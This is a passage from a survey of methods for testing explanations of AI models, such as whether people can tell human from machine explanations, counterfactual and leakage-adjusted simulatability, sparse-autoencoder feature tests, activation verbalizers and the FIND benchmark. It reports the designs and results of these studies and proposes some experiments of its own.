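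In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) compared how well people could identify a machine's decisions with and without a written explanation. They showed 647 participants pairs of decisions from five economic games, one made by a person and one by an early version of ChatGPT. From the decisions alone, participants identified ChatGPT's better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56 percent of the time. ChatGPT always cooperated in that game, while people sometimes betrayed their partners. When participants could also read a short justification for each decision, they did better than chance in four of the five games. ChatGPT's justifications were more technical than people's and often mentioned expected payoffs.

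*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used justifications for yes-or-no answers to 60 dilemmas and everyday questions. The machine answers came from two GPT-3.5 models that were already old when the paper was published. Judges earned a small bonus for each correct identification. They identified the source correctly 64 percent of the time with the earlier model and 71 percent with the later one. The later model tended to repeat the question's wording, and its frequent use of the word "appropriate" made it easier to identify.

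Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 shorten the earlier model's justifications and add typos. A new group of judges did worse on every type of question, and their accuracy fell below 60 percent on the most personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. The judges still treated typos as a sign of a human author, although the rewritten texts had as many as the human ones.

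The judges also agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. That fits Biessmann and Treu's worry that people give human-looking explanations more credit. But Garcia and colleagues did not control what the judges believed, so the judges may instead have attributed arguments to a machine because they disliked them.

*Beyond pass or fail* reports the largest of these experiments, with 3,824 human judges. Each made a single judgement, which avoids repeated answers from the same person. The judges read a short story that involved, for example, a lie or an ironic remark, followed by two answers to a question about a character's thoughts or behaviour. One answer came from a person and the other from GPT-4 or GPT-5. All the answers were correct, so judges couldn't identify the machine by whether its answer was right.

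Against GPT-4, the judges had a d′ of 1.36 when asked to find the machine's answer and 1.10 when asked to find the human's. Against GPT-5, the figures fell to 0.77 and 0.27. These values are not directly comparable with Biessmann and Treu's 0.15, because a judge who sees both answers can compare them, which under the standard theory multiplies d′ by √2. Dividing by √2 gives 0.54 and 0.19 for GPT-5, and the second is about as low as the result for three highlighted words.

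A simple classifier could still identify the human answer from 12 features of the text, including length, punctuation and typing errors. It was right 98 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 93 percent against GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and human judges kept relying on length with GPT-5, even though its answers differed little from people's in length. GPT-5 was a far better judge, with a d′ of about 2, because it relied more on punctuation and typing errors.

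Medical reports show a similar gap between people and classifiers. In *The detectability paradox*, medical experts could tell human reports from machine-written ones about 60 percent of the time, and an automated classifier about 98 percent of the time. *Beyond pass or fail* distinguishes two reasons for a pass. The texts may contain no information about their source, or the judge may fail to use it. Biessmann and Treu had already found evidence for the second reason, because their trained classifier also outperformed people, though by much less.

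#### Feedback and expert answers

Results for other kinds of explanatory text vary widely. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers judged whether feedback came from a fellow student, an expert or a language model. They recognised the language model's feedback 36 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing among three sources. They tended to attribute longer messages to experts, even when all the messages came from the language model.

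Readers did much better in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*. They correctly identified 154 of 160 answers by eye specialists and 112 of 160 by chatbots, an overall accuracy of 83 percent. Familiarity with the human author can also help. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), all seven respondents from a small writing class distinguished their instructor's feedback from that of two AI systems. In a larger programming course, students identified feedback from one of these kinds of system as AI-generated only 35 percent of the time.

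None of these later experiments exactly repeats Biessmann and Treu's test, in which the machine explanations described how a separate classifier had reached its output. The later texts give reasons for a choice, answer a question or comment on a student's work, and the quality of most of them doesn't depend on how the machine worked internally. The later experiments show how well people recognise machine-written reasoning, but not whether such reasoning is harder to recognise when it has to be true of a particular model.

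### When a human-looking explanation is false

A person who has never seen a classifier could write an explanation of its output. The explanation would easily pass a source identification test because a human wrote it, but it might be completely wrong about the classifier.

Researchers have come close to measuring this with images. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) compared maps of where people attend in an image with the maps that explanation methods compute for a model. The human maps were less faithful to the model because people attended to different features from the model. They were more faithful for some object-detection models, which may use information in a more human way. Making a computed map resemble a human one could therefore make it more plausible without making it more faithful.

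A machine judge can also misdescribe how it makes decisions. *Beyond pass or fail* required its GPT-5 judge to explain each decision, then compared these reasons with the features that predicted its choices. GPT-5 named many of the right features but often got their direction wrong. For example, it said that greater detail and readability were signs of a machine author, but it was more likely to attribute detailed, readable explanations to humans. People described their own cues more accurately but used them less well.

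An explanation can also look human because it is faithful. Biessmann and Treu's logistic regression judged film reviews by single words, many of which a person would also choose, so a faithful list of them looks human. A faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier would not, because that model relied on "Posting". Whether an explanation passes as human may therefore depend more on the model than on the explanation method.

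It is also unclear whether developers should want their explanations to pass the test. Biessmann and Treu say that an explanation people can't distinguish from a human one could count as an achievement, but they proposed the test because such explanations may mislead people. They didn't measure whether the workers who were fooled were more likely to accept the model's wrong labels, which is the harm they had in mind.

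*A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test in which a leading expert acts as judge, accepting or rejecting solutions from an AI system and from another expert. The experimenter then compares the acceptance rates. If some of the solutions were wrong, the experimenter could also measure how often an explanation persuaded the judge to accept an error, without asking the judge whether a human or a machine wrote it.

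### A version with a hidden task

Biessmann and Treu's judges knew the task and had just done it themselves, so a judge shown three highlighted words could consider whether she would have chosen them. Hiding the task from judges would make this comparison impossible, but no published source identification test appears to have done so.

*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) proposes the exercise most similar to the reverse Turing test. People study the past outputs of several models, with or without explanations, and then match a new output to the model that produced it. Since every source is a model, the exercise tests whether people have learned how each one behaves, which is closer to forward prediction than to telling a human from a machine.

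The following design is a construction, meant to show what hiding the task could add. It uses Gonzalez and Søgaard's verb tense classifier:

1. People who know the task label a set of sentences and mark the three words that decided each label. LIME selects three words for the classifier's label on the same sentences.
2. The experimenter keeps only sentences that both the person and the classifier labelled correctly, so that mistakes can't reveal the source. *Dual Turing Test* proposes a general rule of this kind, under which human and machine answers must reach a minimum quality and differ in quality by no more than a fixed amount.
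3. Judges see the labels as "A" and "B". The experimenter tells half of them that the labels refer to tense and tells the others nothing.
4. All judges study 20 explanations with the source revealed, and then judge the source of 20 new ones.
5. The experimenter compares d′ between the two groups.

In the earlier example, "The dogs that the farmer owned were barking at the gate", a person might mark "were", "barking" and "dogs", while LIME might mark "were", "owned" and "gate". A judge who knows that the task is about tense has reason to find "gate" odd and answer "machine". A judge who doesn't know the task can't tell that "gate" is irrelevant, so she has to rely on patterns in the 20 training examples, such as one source choosing neighbouring words more often.

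If only the informed judges can tell the sources apart, then an explanation looks human when it agrees with the reader's own idea of the answer. If both groups can distinguish them equally well, they are probably using a surface pattern. A developer could remove such a pattern, perhaps by making LIME prefer neighbouring words, and the explanations would pass as human more often without becoming more faithful. The experimenter could also ask the judges to predict the classifier's labels for new sentences, to see whether they learn more about the classifier from explanations that people recognise as a machine's.

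Sessions should be short. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (*Can Humans Tell?*, 2026) found that people judging news texts became less accurate after about 30 judgements in a row. Their 1,054 participants averaged only about two judgements each, so this finding must come from a small minority, but it is a reasonable argument for stopping at 20 judgements.

The experiment would need about 400 judgements per group, or 20 people making 20 judgements each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 in d′. It would need more if answers from the same person resemble one another. The experimenter would also have to check in a pilot study that people who know the task can tell the explanations apart. If they did no better than Biessmann and Treu's workers, who had a d′ of 0.15, hiding the task could hardly lower d′ by 0.5.

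## Testing explanations of language models, and using models as participants

A language model can answer a question and then write an explanation of its answer, which the classifiers that LIME explains can't do. The explanation may be fluent and factually correct but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers test for this with forward prediction by showing participants the explanation and asking them to predict the model's answers to other questions. Asking them to predict the original answer would be a poor test because the explanation usually contains or implies it.

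### Counterfactual simulatability

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, built this kind of counterfactual prediction into a test of "counterfactual simulatability". One of their examples uses GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork.
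2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation should help people answer, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
3. A person reads the explanation and infers what the model would answer to each new question. Here the natural inference is "yes". If the explanation doesn't imply any answer, the question drops out.
4. The experimenter puts the new questions to the model and compares its answers with the person's. GPT-4 answered "no" about pork belly.

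GPT-4's explanation was accurate about Morocco, but anyone who relied on it would have made the wrong prediction about GPT-4.

The main score is precision, the share of inferred answers that match the model's:

precision = (1 / |C|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

Here C is the set of related questions to which the person could infer an answer, h(x′) is the inferred answer to question x′, and o(x′) is the model's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If a person infers answers to eight of ten questions and six of those answers match the model's, precision is 0.75.

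An explanation could achieve perfect precision by applying only to near copies of the original question. Chen and colleagues therefore also score generality, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in C:

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″)

Chen and colleagues try three measures of similarity α. The simplest ignores common words such as "is" and "to", and divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two. "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six words, so their similarity is 0.5. An invented third question, "Do Moroccan supermarkets sell bacon?", shares no words with either. The average similarity of the three pairs is therefore 0.17, and generality is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. Chen and colleagues find almost no correlation between generality and precision.

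People disagree about what an explanation implies. When a model explained that monkeys don't outlive humans by comparing their average lifespans, some annotators thought this told them how it would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Others thought it didn't, because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues told annotators to judge whether the explanation logically implies an answer, and to use their own common knowledge only for what the explanation doesn't cover. This can lower a model's precision even when its answers are consistent with its explanation. For example, a model may explain that omnivores can use chopsticks but answer that pigs can't, because it lacks the information that pigs are omnivores.

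The table gives precision in percent for two tasks, answering factual yes-or-no questions and judging which of two replies people would prefer. The models either reasoned before answering or explained their answers afterwards. People made the predictions for the factual questions, and GPT-4 made them for the preference judgements.

| | GPT-3.5, reasoning first | GPT-3.5, explaining afterwards | GPT-4, reasoning first | GPT-4, explaining afterwards |
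|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Preference judgements | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

The results show no clear difference between reasoning given before an answer and a justification given afterward in how much they reveal about the answer, though one might expect the earlier reasoning to reveal more.

No participant predicted the answers without an explanation, so these scores don't show how much the explanations helped. The models answered about 76 percent of the original factual questions correctly, and average precision was about 80 percent. If the models were equally accurate on the new questions, a participant who ignored the explanations and always predicted the correct answer could have scored almost as well.

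A check by Chen and colleagues shows that participants did use the explanations. When the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. People who relied only on their own knowledge would not have been misled like this. The check does not measure how much a normal explanation helps.

Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.01, while raters' plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.39 with each other. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the model more predictable.

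### What explanations added in later studies

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline. Their 28 volunteers saw a factual question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one. Language models wrote some of the follow-up questions, and Hong and Roth made the others by changing the original question in one of four ways. GPT-4 was already an old model by then. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

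| Source of the follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Replaced a key term | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Reversed an assumption | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| All questions | 0.614 | 0.634 |

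Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both people and language models. The evidence that they help people is weak. People's overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 14 answers out of 700, with 100 questions of each kind. The standard error is larger than that gain, at about 2.6 points if the answers are independent. The choice of follow-up question affected accuracy much more than the explanation did. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.82 depending on that choice.

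The explanations raised participants' average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale but hardly improved their accuracy. Hong and Roth describe cases in which a persuasive detail led participants to abandon a correct prediction. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

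Language models gained far more than people did when they acted as participants. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 0.31 on average and a stronger model's by about 0.15. These averages include explanations from three models, whereas people saw only GPT-4's. The models could also decline to guess. If a missing guess counted as an error, as the weaker model's low scores suggest, some of that model's gain may have come from guessing more often.

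Explanations also made the models less likely to repeat the original answer when predicting the next one. The drop was often 20 to 30 percentage points when GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up question.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also used models to make the predictions. Explanations from every model tested improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which reduced errors by 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Very weak models explained themselves poorly, but above a modest level of ability, larger models were not reliably better at it. The gains are good evidence that the explanations contain information about the models that wrote them. They don't show whether people can use that information, and Hong and Roth's volunteers benefited little from it.

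### Features whose rule nobody knows

Researchers also try to explain single parts of a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", chosen from many thousands. For example, one feature might become active on units of measurement, such as "kg" and "tons". This rule emerged in training and nobody assigned it, so the experimenter has to infer it from examples, as a participant does.

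In the usual test, one language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of the feature, such as "units of measurement". Another model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. It predicts either how strongly the feature activates at each word or only whether a text or a highlighted word activates it. A low score could mean that the feature follows no clear rule, that the description is poor, or that the predicting model used the description badly.

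Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, removed the description from the test. They adapted an exercise in which people find the word that doesn't belong in a list. Their participants see five short texts. Four activate the feature, with the activating words highlighted, and the fifth is an intruder with random words highlighted. A participant who guesses will be right 20 percent of the time. The exercise resembles a forward prediction test with four training examples and no explanation method. Earlier experiments on image networks instead showed people two images and asked which one strongly activated part of the network.

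The authors acted as the human participants. They found the intruder 64 percent of the time on 105 features from a small language model, and 78 percent of the time when the examples came from the feature's strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80 percent for about a third of the features and below 30 percent for one in seven.

The test can overestimate how well people understand a feature. If four texts happen to be recipes and the intruder is about football, a participant can find the intruder without noticing that the feature responds to units of measurement. Taking the intruder from another recipe would make the test harder. The random highlights could also reveal the intruder, because real features often activate on several neighbouring words. The experimenter could check for this by highlighting the words that activate some other feature.

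A feature may also activate strongly on one kind of text and weakly on another. In another experiment, all five texts activated the feature, but one activated it much more weakly or strongly than the rest. When the weakest example was placed among four of the strongest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51 percent of the time. If the feature detected only one thing, weak and strong examples would look alike, and accuracy would be near 20 percent. A description based only on the strongest examples may therefore fail to predict the weaker ones.

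### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

An explanation can help a participant predict a model's output by revealing it. Pruthi and colleagues prevented this by withholding explanations during the test. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, instead showed the explanations and measured which ones revealed the output.

Their participant was T5, a language model they trained to predict another model's outputs. During training, they sometimes removed the input or the explanation so that T5 learned to predict from either one alone. For each test item, T5 then predicted the other model's output ŷ from the input x alone, from the explanation e alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if T5 correctly predicts ŷ from e alone.

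Let 1[ŷ | x, e] be 1 if the prediction from the input and explanation is correct and 0 otherwise, and let 1[ŷ | x] be the same for the input alone. The score is

LAS₁ = average of (1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]) over the leaking explanations

LAS₀ = the same average over the other explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose a test has 100 items with these results:

| Explanations | Items | Correct from input alone | Correct from input and explanation | Average gain |
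|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 76 | +0.20 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 10 | 8 | −0.10 |

Overall, the explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 70 to 84, a gain of 14 points. LAS is only (0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.05, or 5 points, because the explanations that didn't give the output away lowered accuracy.

Hase and colleagues found this pattern in real data. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, T5 correctly predicted 93.7 percent of one model's outputs when given its explanations. Those explanations had a LAS score of −15.8 points, because the ones that did not leak tended to mislead T5. Explanations written by people scored 4.3 points on this task, compared with 6.7 for the best explanation method. On commonsense questions, they scored 14.7, compared with 10.3 for the best method.

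Crowdworkers' ratings did not track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, which is another reason not to judge explanations by ratings.

The adjustment has weaknesses. Hase and colleagues estimate that 97 percent of the human explanations for the sentence task leaked, so the other 3 percent determined half of the score. Explanations that leak can also be reasonable. For a question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, one reasonable explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", which gives away the answer "exhaustion". Hase and colleagues accept that good explanations often leak, so they separate leaking explanations instead of discarding them.

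An experimenter could apply the method to the Reverse Turing Test by showing some participants only LIME's three highlighted words and asking them to guess the model's label. If those participants often guessed correctly, the main group might also be inferring the label from the highlighted words.

### How well models stand in for people

Testing explanations with people takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues needed about 30 human judgements for each explanation of a factual answer, because three people judged each of ten related questions. Hase and colleagues played the participant's role themselves for 600 items, which took 1,800 responses and covered less than 1 percent of their data. Paulo and Belrose judged 105 features by hand, while Llama 3.1 70B judged 3,700 features in the experiment on activation strength.

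The savings are worthwhile only if the model's scores track people's scores, which the studies measured in different ways. Cohen's kappa (κ) is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The correlations r and ρ measure whether a model and people give high scores to the same items.

| Study and task | Model participant | Agreement with people | Agreement among people |
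|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, factual questions | GPT-4 | κ = 0.49 | κ = 0.50 |
| Chen and colleagues, factual questions | GPT-3.5 | κ = 0.34 | κ = 0.50 |
| Chen and colleagues, preference judgements | GPT-4 | κ = 0.30 | κ = 0.27 |
| Hase and colleagues, whether an explanation leaks | T5 | ρ = 0.53 | – |
| Hase and colleagues, effect of an explanation on one item | T5 | ρ = 0.29 | – |
| Paulo and Belrose, finding the intruder | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | r = 0.83 | r = 0.87 |
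| Hong and Roth, predicting a follow-up answer | Unnamed judge | 60% the same answer | – |

Weaker models are poor substitutes for human participants. In the intruder test, the correlation with people was at least 0.76 for four strong models but only 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, which found the intruder 27 percent of the time.

The high correlation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from averaging many trials for each feature, which cancels out much of the noise in single answers. It shows that the model and the authors largely agreed on which features were easy, though the authors were mostly more accurate. For Hong and Roth's single yes-or-no predictions, agreement was only 60 percent, and explanations helped the models far more than they helped people. A strong model may be good enough to rank thousands of features, but its gain from an explanation is a poor estimate of how much people would gain.

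Hase and colleagues found that people were better at predicting people's answers and T5 was better at predicting models' answers, by an average of about 13 percentage points. Models may predict other models' mistakes better than people do. But T5 had trained on the outputs it was predicting, and the human participants had no training.

### Model participants also have prior knowledge

A language model in a forward prediction test can answer from its own knowledge, much as a person with belief bias does. Poché and colleagues gave language models a description of a classifier's task and the names of its classes, but no training examples, classifier outputs or explanations. The models still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They may have given the correct answers, which are easier to work out than how the classifier behaves.

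Explicitly telling the models to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Poché and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that models ignore explanations. Still, a high score is not enough to show that a model used them.

#### Descriptions of a model's internal activations

Prior knowledge causes a similar problem for methods that translate a model's internal activations into text. These methods feed a target model's activations into a second language model, the verbalizer, and ask it a question about them. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers contain anything one couldn't get from the target's input text. The study was presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged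 Information?*.

Li and colleagues tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation for one word into the verbalizer. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for every word and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them. They used an existing benchmark in which, for example, the target processes a text about the United States and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. As a control, they gave the verbalizer the original text and the question, without any activations.

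With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, average accuracy was 0.64 for LIT, 0.38 for Patchscopes and 0.64 for the control. With Ministral 8B, the control beat both methods. The verbalizer can already say, for example, that the United States uses the dollar, so the benchmark can't show whether it got that answer from the target.

A verbalizer could also recover the input text from the activations and answer from that. To see whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text. When they gave the reconstructions to an ordinary language model, its average accuracy was 0.64, the same as LIT's.

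Li and colleagues then invented people and trained the target on facts about them, such as their home country and favourite food. The verbalizer had never seen these facts. In one dataset, the facts matched what the names suggest. In another, they shuffled the facts so that the names were no longer a clue. In a third, both the names and the facts were fictional. The table gives accuracy for the person's home country.

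| Facts about invented people | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the name | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Fictional | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's accuracy collapsed when the facts no longer matched the names, so a test using only matching facts might have suggested that it could read the target's knowledge. When a verbalizer received activations from a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones, because its answers were mostly those it would have given on its own.

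The zeros for the fictional facts are less informative, since a verbalizer may be unable to produce a made-up word even if the activations contain the fact. The shuffled facts used ordinary words, so the failure there is more informative.

Li and colleagues also did the reverse, teaching fictional facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. LIT still gave the "right" answers 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because each kind had at most ten possible answers, but none could have come from the target's knowledge. They used fairly small models and don't claim that such methods are useless. Their results show that a benchmark needs facts that the target knows and the verbalizer does not. Gonzalez and Søgaard hid their tasks for much the same reason.

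#### Controls for a model participant

An experimenter can find out where a model participant's score comes from by removing or replacing one source of information at a time:

| Control | What the participant receives | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | The input, without an explanation | It can predict the output from its own knowledge |
| Explanation only | The explanation, without the input | The explanation gives away the output |
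| Shuffled explanations | An explanation written for a different input | It does not need the content of the right explanation |
| No access to the model | A description whose author saw the input but not the model's outputs or internals | The description is about the input or the world, not the model |

The experimenter should compare the main score with all of these, just as a test of LIME needs a comparison with random highlights.

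If the model gives only two answers, half of the shuffled explanations may still support the right one. The experimenter can shuffle only among explanations of the same output, which preserves any leak of the output but removes the reasons specific to the input. Shuffling only among explanations of the opposite output instead makes the leak misleading. A participant who scores equally well in both conditions is probably ignoring the explanations.

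### FIND and rules with a known answer

Nobody can check an explanation of a real network against a known correct one. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 artificial functions whose correct explanations are known, including 1,000 on numbers and 1,000 on strings of letters. One string function reverses a word and replaces "a" with "b", turning "apple" into "elppb". Other functions imitate parts of a language model, for instance by mapping a country to its capital or responding to words about road transport. Some of these have exceptions, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

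The explanation method can run a function on inputs but has no access to its code. In one session, GPT-4 tested a few random words and got 0.98 for "car" and almost zero for "cat" and "tree". It then tried other vehicles and got 0.98 for "bus" and almost zero for "boat" and "airplane". GPT-4 concluded that the function responded to ground transport, which is close to the real rule.

Schwettmann and colleagues scored the explanations by using them to make predictions. For functions on numbers and strings, the method also had to write code, and they compared the code's outputs with those of the real function. For explanations in words, another language model read the explanation and chose which of three examples came from the function. They had trained this model for the task, and its choices correlated strongly with people's.

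The scoring method makes a large difference. When GPT-4 investigated string functions on its own, its code succeeded on 23 percent of them, but its explanations in words had a success rate of 82 percent. A description can be good enough to choose among three examples but too vague to reproduce the function. For functions with exceptions, only two of the ten test questions involved the exception, so an explanation that missed it could still lead the judge to eight correct answers.

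Even with this lenient scoring, the best system failed to explain 48 percent of the functions adequately. It often did better when it started with some useful examples, which raised GPT-4's success rate on functions that respond to a concept from 56 to 89 percent. This was apparently because GPT-4's own first guesses were common words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds to spiders. Newer models may do much better than these models from 2023.

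FIND's functions would make good hidden tasks for a Reverse Turing Test. Suppose participants study examples from a function that returns a country's capital, or 0 if the country is in Asia, and are then given Japan. Participants relying on what they know about the world would answer "Tokyo", so an answer of "0" shows that a participant has learned something about the function. Because the experimenter knows the rule, she can give one group a true explanation and another group a false one. If the true explanation doesn't help, the problem is that people can't use it, since it describes the function correctly.

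Schwettmann and colleagues regard success on FIND as necessary but not sufficient for explaining real models. FIND's functions are much tidier than most of what a network learns, and the benchmark tests only what a method can find out by running them. A method that reads a network's internal activations would need a different benchmark, with known rules built into the network.

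## What a score says about an explanation's usefulness

If participants predict a model's outputs better with explanations than without, that result shows a benefit only for those participants, that model, those inputs and that display. Gonzalez and Søgaard found their largest gain, 15 percentage points on hate speech, when people with some knowledge of computer science predicted the outputs of a weak classifier. The tweets were chosen to include extra mistakes, and the explanations shaded three words grey. A developer usually wants to know more, such as whether the explanation is true or whether doctors would make fewer mistakes with it. A gain in forward prediction can't settle either question by itself.

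### From prediction to faithfulness

A false explanation can raise scores if it happens to lead readers to the right outputs. Suppose a bank's classifier rejects every loan applicant who lives south of a river and accepts everyone who lives north of it. It ignores income. But most people south of the river are poor, and an explanation method that fits a simple rule to the classifier's past decisions reports that it rejects people on low incomes. Participants then predict its decisions on 100 applicants:

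| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| South of the river (rejected) | 45 | 5 |
| North of the river (accepted) | 5 | 45 |

Even though the explanation is false, a participant who believes it gets 90 of the 100 decisions right, while someone who guesses gets about 50.

Counterfactual prediction would expose the error, provided the experimenter changes the right feature. If she raises the income of a poor applicant from the south, the participant will predict acceptance, but the classifier will still reject the applicant. Changing only applicants' ages would not reveal the error, because age affects neither the classifier nor the supposed rule. A test can distinguish two explanations only on inputs where they imply different outputs, and an ordinary sample may contain few of these.

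Some false explanations would pass every test of this kind. For example, two programs might both return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, one by adding the numbers in turn and the other by multiplying n by n + 1 and halving the result. Someone who believes that the multiplying program adds the numbers in turn will still predict its output perfectly for every n. To discover the mistake, an experimenter has to change something inside the program. When n is 4, raising the adding program's running total from 6 to 7 after three steps would change its output from 10 to 11, but the multiplying program has no running total to change.

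Researchers do something similar with neural networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey attempts to explain models by their internal mechanisms and recommend causal tests that don't involve human participants. To check whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, an experimenter replaces its activity with reference values and measures how much performance the model loses:

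necessity = 1 − (performance with the component replaced) / (normal performance)

If performance falls from 80 to 20, necessity is 0.75. To check whether the component is sufficient, the researcher replaces everything else and measures how much performance remains. She should also run both tests on random components of the same size. Such explanations are rarely complete. According to Barez and colleagues, the components researchers identify for a behaviour typically explain 60 to 80 percent of its variance.

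People can also predict badly from a true explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from BagNet, an image classifier that makes a heatmap for each class and predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total. The heatmaps are part of the model's own calculation, so they are faithful to it. Participants saw four of them and had to pick the class the model had predicted, which meant finding the reddest one. They succeeded 50 percent of the time when the model was right and 30 percent when it was wrong, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The four heatmaps apparently looked too similar to tell apart reliably.

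### From a few test items to understanding

A participant in a forward prediction test may answer only 15 items, but the model could receive millions of different inputs. Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, examine how far anyone can check that a person understands a system. Their criterion, like the Turing test, concerns behaviour. They consider a system interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs.

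The main example is Donald Duck, who has misplaced the manual for his thermostat. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a display that runs from 0 to 10. With the wheel at 6, the display shows 1 and Donald is too hot. With the wheel at 4, it shows 2 and he is comfortable. He starts to think of position 6 as high heat and position 4 as medium heat.

Donald now has two ways to reach a conclusion. He can let the thermostat respond and translate its display into comfort or discomfort, or he can translate the wheel position into heat and work out for himself how he will feel. If he understands the thermostat, the conclusions agree. In simplified notation,

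τ(m(a)) = h(τ(a))

where a is an action such as turning the wheel, m(a) is the machine's response, h is the person's own reasoning, and τ translates the machine's terms into his. Barbiero and colleagues call this property "inference equivariance". A forward prediction test checks it for one input at a time.

The property can hold for some inputs and fail for others. Donald may be right about positions 3 and 4 but not know what happens at 8. To be certain it always holds, he would have to check every state of the system, and a system with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states. Even a 20-word review has more than a million versions if each word can be present or absent. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that direct verification is intractable.

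A test score can't guarantee that a participant would be right on every input, but it can give a good estimate of how often they would be. If the test items are a random sample, 15 correct answers out of 15 imply with 95 percent confidence that the participant would be right on at least 82 percent of such inputs, however many there are. About 300 correct answers in a row would raise that figure to 99 percent. The main difficulty is with rare inputs, which a random test can easily miss. If a model misbehaves on one input in 3,000, a random test of 15 items has a 0.5 percent chance of including such a case, and a test of 300 has only about a 10 percent chance.

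Barbiero and colleagues propose building models that people can check in small pieces. They imagine a thermostat with 365 knobs. Only one knob works on any given day, and a light shows which one. If each knob had two settings, Donald would have to check 730 cases instead of 2³⁶⁵. In their design for a self-driving car, a neural network detects concepts such as an ambulance or a green light and sets the weights of a simple formula that determines whether the car brakes. A passenger can follow the formula without knowing how the network recognises an ambulance.

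But Donald saves this work only if he can trust the light. Someone must confirm that the other 364 knobs are idle, or that what the network treats as an ambulance is actually an ambulance. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts need to be checked separately, and they report no experiments with people.

They also argue that methods like LIME complicate matters further, because LIME's linear model has to match the classifier and the reader has to understand the linear model. A forward prediction score measures both together, so a participant might even score well by happening to misread an inaccurate explanation in the right way.

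### Catching a model's mistakes

In practice, a person often sees the model's output and has to decide whether to accept it. This is a different skill from predicting the output, and Kim and colleagues measured both with the same explanations. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one study, participants saw a photograph of a bird and four heatmaps from GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed to a prediction. Each heatmap was for a different, unnamed species. Participants chose the species they thought was correct and the one they thought the model had predicted.

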